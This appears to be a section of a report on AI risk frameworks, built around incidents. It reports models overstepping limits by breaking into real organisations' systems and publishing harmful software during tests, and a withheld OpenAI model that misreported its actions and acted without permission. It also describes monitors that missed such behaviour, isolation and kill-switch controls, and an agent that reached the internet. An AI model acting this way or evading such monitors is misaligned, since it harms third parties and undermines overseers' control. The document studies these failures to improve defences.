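Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected. In one scenario, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, the model published harmful software on a public site. The software stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

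The sixth decision on the refund agent's list is what a system can reach on the network. Both companies correctly decided here that the environment should be sealed, but nobody checked that it was.

This makes the case difficult for most of the frameworks in the earlier sections, because they record what a team believes about its system. Under GovTech's framework, developers declare whether their agent has internet access. These developers would have answered no in good faith, and the framework would have left out the risks linked to internet access. A threat modeller's diagram would have shown no connection to the internet, and NIST's Map 4.2 would have produced an entry such as "practice environment: no internet access".

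The ISO/IEC 42001 controls on suppliers come closer to addressing the cause, since they might have led the two companies to write down who was responsible for the isolation. But a contract clause alone would not have closed the connection. NIST's Measure 2.7, on evaluating security, could have led an evaluator to test the connection, if they had thought of it.

Anthropic's own rules are now much more specific. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards should now:

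- block every outside connection by default, except the one to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation
- have the model try to escape from the test environment beforehand, under close human supervision
- confirm that the task has a solution, because agents with an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it
- state in the prompt which targets and actions are in scope
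- monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model leaves that scope

Engineers can write a test for the rule about connections in minutes. Before each run, a script tries to contact an outside address, and the run starts only if the attempt fails. The retailer could run the same script on the refund agent's server, allowing connections only to the mail server and the payment provider.

Anthropic also wants prompts to contain instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If a claim is false, the model has a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

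### An assessment that missed the problem

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, but by September it had changed its mind. It restarted the models from various points in the recorded runs and edited the evidence they saw, to find out whether they would act differently. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the harmful software, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

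The company's pre-release audits of its models gave no warning of anything this severe. None of the audits had included a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and gave mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real. In a new test of this kind, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing to about 30% of the time.

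This suggests that more specific requirements would not be enough. Anthropic's auditors used far more detailed tests than the general standards prescribe and still missed a situation nobody had thought of. A sealed network would have contained the models anyway, just as the refund agent's payment constraint holds however the model behaves.

One of the newer controls would have failed too. When Anthropic tried its current monitors on the recorded runs, a type that reads a model's written reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. The retailer's second checker has a similar weakness to the monitor that reads reasoning, because it reads the same email as the first model.

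### A model that OpenAI kept back

An assessment did change OpenAI's plans for GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which was due in October. Zeff (2026), writing for the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas: it was less honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

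The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up something of value. That makes the decision stronger evidence than a policy document would be.

General frameworks cover the decision whether to release a model. NIST's Manage 1.1 calls for determining whether development or deployment should proceed. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* suggests that companies set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause if the matching safeguards are missing. A company could follow either text and still release the model, because neither contains a threshold for honesty or asking permission.

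The assessment probably mattered because it had authority behind it. OpenAI had given the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe risks from capable models, sets only the loose criterion that risks be "sufficiently minimized", but it specifies who decides. A group of senior staff makes recommendations, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. Simons and Broniatowski's simulated system owners rarely had such a route to a decision. Public pressure may also have helped, since the decision followed a summer of incidents with AI agents.

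The retailer can copy the comparison with a predecessor. When the supplier offers a new model, the team can run the same honest claims and injected emails through both versions and refuse the update if the new one does worse. The test needs enough cases, because a drop from 95% to 93% on 300 honest claims is only six more errors, which could easily be chance. The comparison would also let through a bad new model if the old one was no better.

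### Thirty-five seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's controls at three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to the public. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. A restricted environment limits what each model may do, a virtual machine separates the job from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI keeps testing these layers by having teams of its strongest models look for a way out.

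OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The halt happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to program a stop function. If Control Room goes down, the output also stops.

| Subject | General wording | OpenAI's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a system | Mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" it (NIST, Manage 2.4) | Output ends within 35 seconds of the decision, or if the stop system fails |
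| Network access | Evaluate security and document the result (NIST, Measure 2.7) | No internet connection in training, with three layers of isolation |
| Pausing | Be prepared to pause if safeguards are missing (UK government) | The job ends automatically if a monitor detects internet access |
| Moving to the next stage | Determine whether deployment should proceed (NIST, Manage 1.1) | A safety review of the model and its safeguards |

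Isolation is easier to specify than good behaviour, and an engineer could write tests for the top three rows from OpenAI's wording alone. To test the halt, they could send 100 stop orders to dummy jobs and measure the longest delay, then switch off Control Room and check that the output ends. The bottom row is the one that covers decisions like that on GPT-6.1 Astra, and it is hardly more specific than NIST's text.

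A general standard could require every organisation to state its longest halt time, test it, and specify what happens when the stop mechanism fails. That would suit a retailer as well as an AI laboratory. The standard couldn't sensibly adopt OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds for everyone, because that figure results from how long the company's system stores a permission before checking it again, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

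The 35 seconds start only once someone has decided to stop. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an earlier incident, on 20 September, in which an agent reached the internet from a training environment. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours.

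If the refund agent settled a claim every ten seconds, as assumed in the section on hazard analysis, the same delays would cost the retailer up to:

| Delay | Payments | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds, from decision to halt | 4 | 800 euros |
| 18 minutes, until a person looks at the alert | 108 | 21,600 euros |
| 2.5 hours, until the job stops | 900 | 180,000 euros |

A faster switch saves little time if people take hours to decide to use it. OpenAI apparently also had a rule to limit this delay. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported ten days before the incident that responders must pause an agent's activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. If that rule already applied to the September job, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. Even a specific requirement needs something to enforce it, such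 as a timer that stops the job unless a person objects.

### Hindsight and selection

The control on separating environments is easy to pick out once you know that an agent deleted a live database. In June 2025 it was one of 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27001, and nothing marked it as the one Replit's customer would soon need. In the Anthropic case, checking the connection before every run also looks obvious now, but so would many other checks if something else had gone wrong.

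Companies also choose what to disclose. The Replit incident became public because a customer wrote about it. Anthropic and OpenAI published unusually detailed accounts of their own failures, and OpenAI's disclosure policy lets any employee propose an incident for publication. Still, a company has more reason to announce that it held back a model than to announce that one barely passed. Failures that a framework prevented usually produce no report. The organisations that didn't notice Anthropic's models in their systems couldn't have reported anything.

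The incident records have no comparison group. Suppose 90% of companies with AI agents follow only general frameworks. About 90% of incidents would then happen at those companies even if the frameworks had no effect on safety. To isolate the effect, researchers would need incident rates for similar companies with and without more specific rules.

Completed assessments could give a more representative picture, because Canadian departments have to fill them in whether or not anything goes wrong. Researchers could check how a department's answers and the system's design changed between the design stage and just before launch. They would also need the team's reasons for each change, since a department can lower its score without changing the system, and a design can change for reasons unrelated to the assessment. For the refund agent, a useful record would be a dated line such as "removed the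 account field from the payment tool after the question about fraud".

### Why one assessment is not enough

NIST announced its mathematical proof in favour of continuous monitoring on 9 June 2026. The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine could check, leaves some true statement about numbers unprovable. Adding that statement as an axiom leaves another true statement unprovable. The natural parallel in security is that any fixed set of safeguards leaves some attack open, and if engineers add a safeguard against that attack, the new set will still leave another one open.

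A shorter argument, in the style of Alan Turing, shows how such limits arise. Suppose a checker correctly labels every program "safe" if it will never make a wrong payment and "unsafe" if it will. A programmer then writes a program that runs the checker on its own code, makes a wrong payment if the label is "safe", and never makes one if the label is "unsafe". Either label is wrong, so no such checker can exist.

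Such arguments concern all possible programs or attacks, and they don't rule out certainty about particular ones. In the redesigned refund agent, an engineer can prove that, for every input, the payment step takes the amount and destination from the order record, and has to repeat the proof only when the code changes. Nobody can be as certain about how the quarantined model will interpret every possible email, so that part needs continued monitoring.

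A single round of tests can easily miss a rare failure. Anthropic reported six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried the same independent risk, testers would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one break-in. The real runs weren't independent, since four of the six break-ins happened in the same scenario. Checking the network connection before each run uses far fewer resources than running that many tests.

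Most frameworks call for some reassessment, often after a significant change. A rule like that depends on somebody noticing the change, so it would not have exposed Anthropic's open connection, because nobody knew there was anything to reassess. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a fixed trigger for the most advanced models, with structured safety documentation required before any reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI regards full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, as a goal.

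Monitoring also achieves little if people ignore the results. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The retailer can avoid this for payments by having software compare each payment with the order record and disable the payment tool at the first mismatch. A person has to interpret a rise in refusals among customers who write the local language poorly, so the retailer should decide in advance who checks those figures each week and who may change the agent in response.
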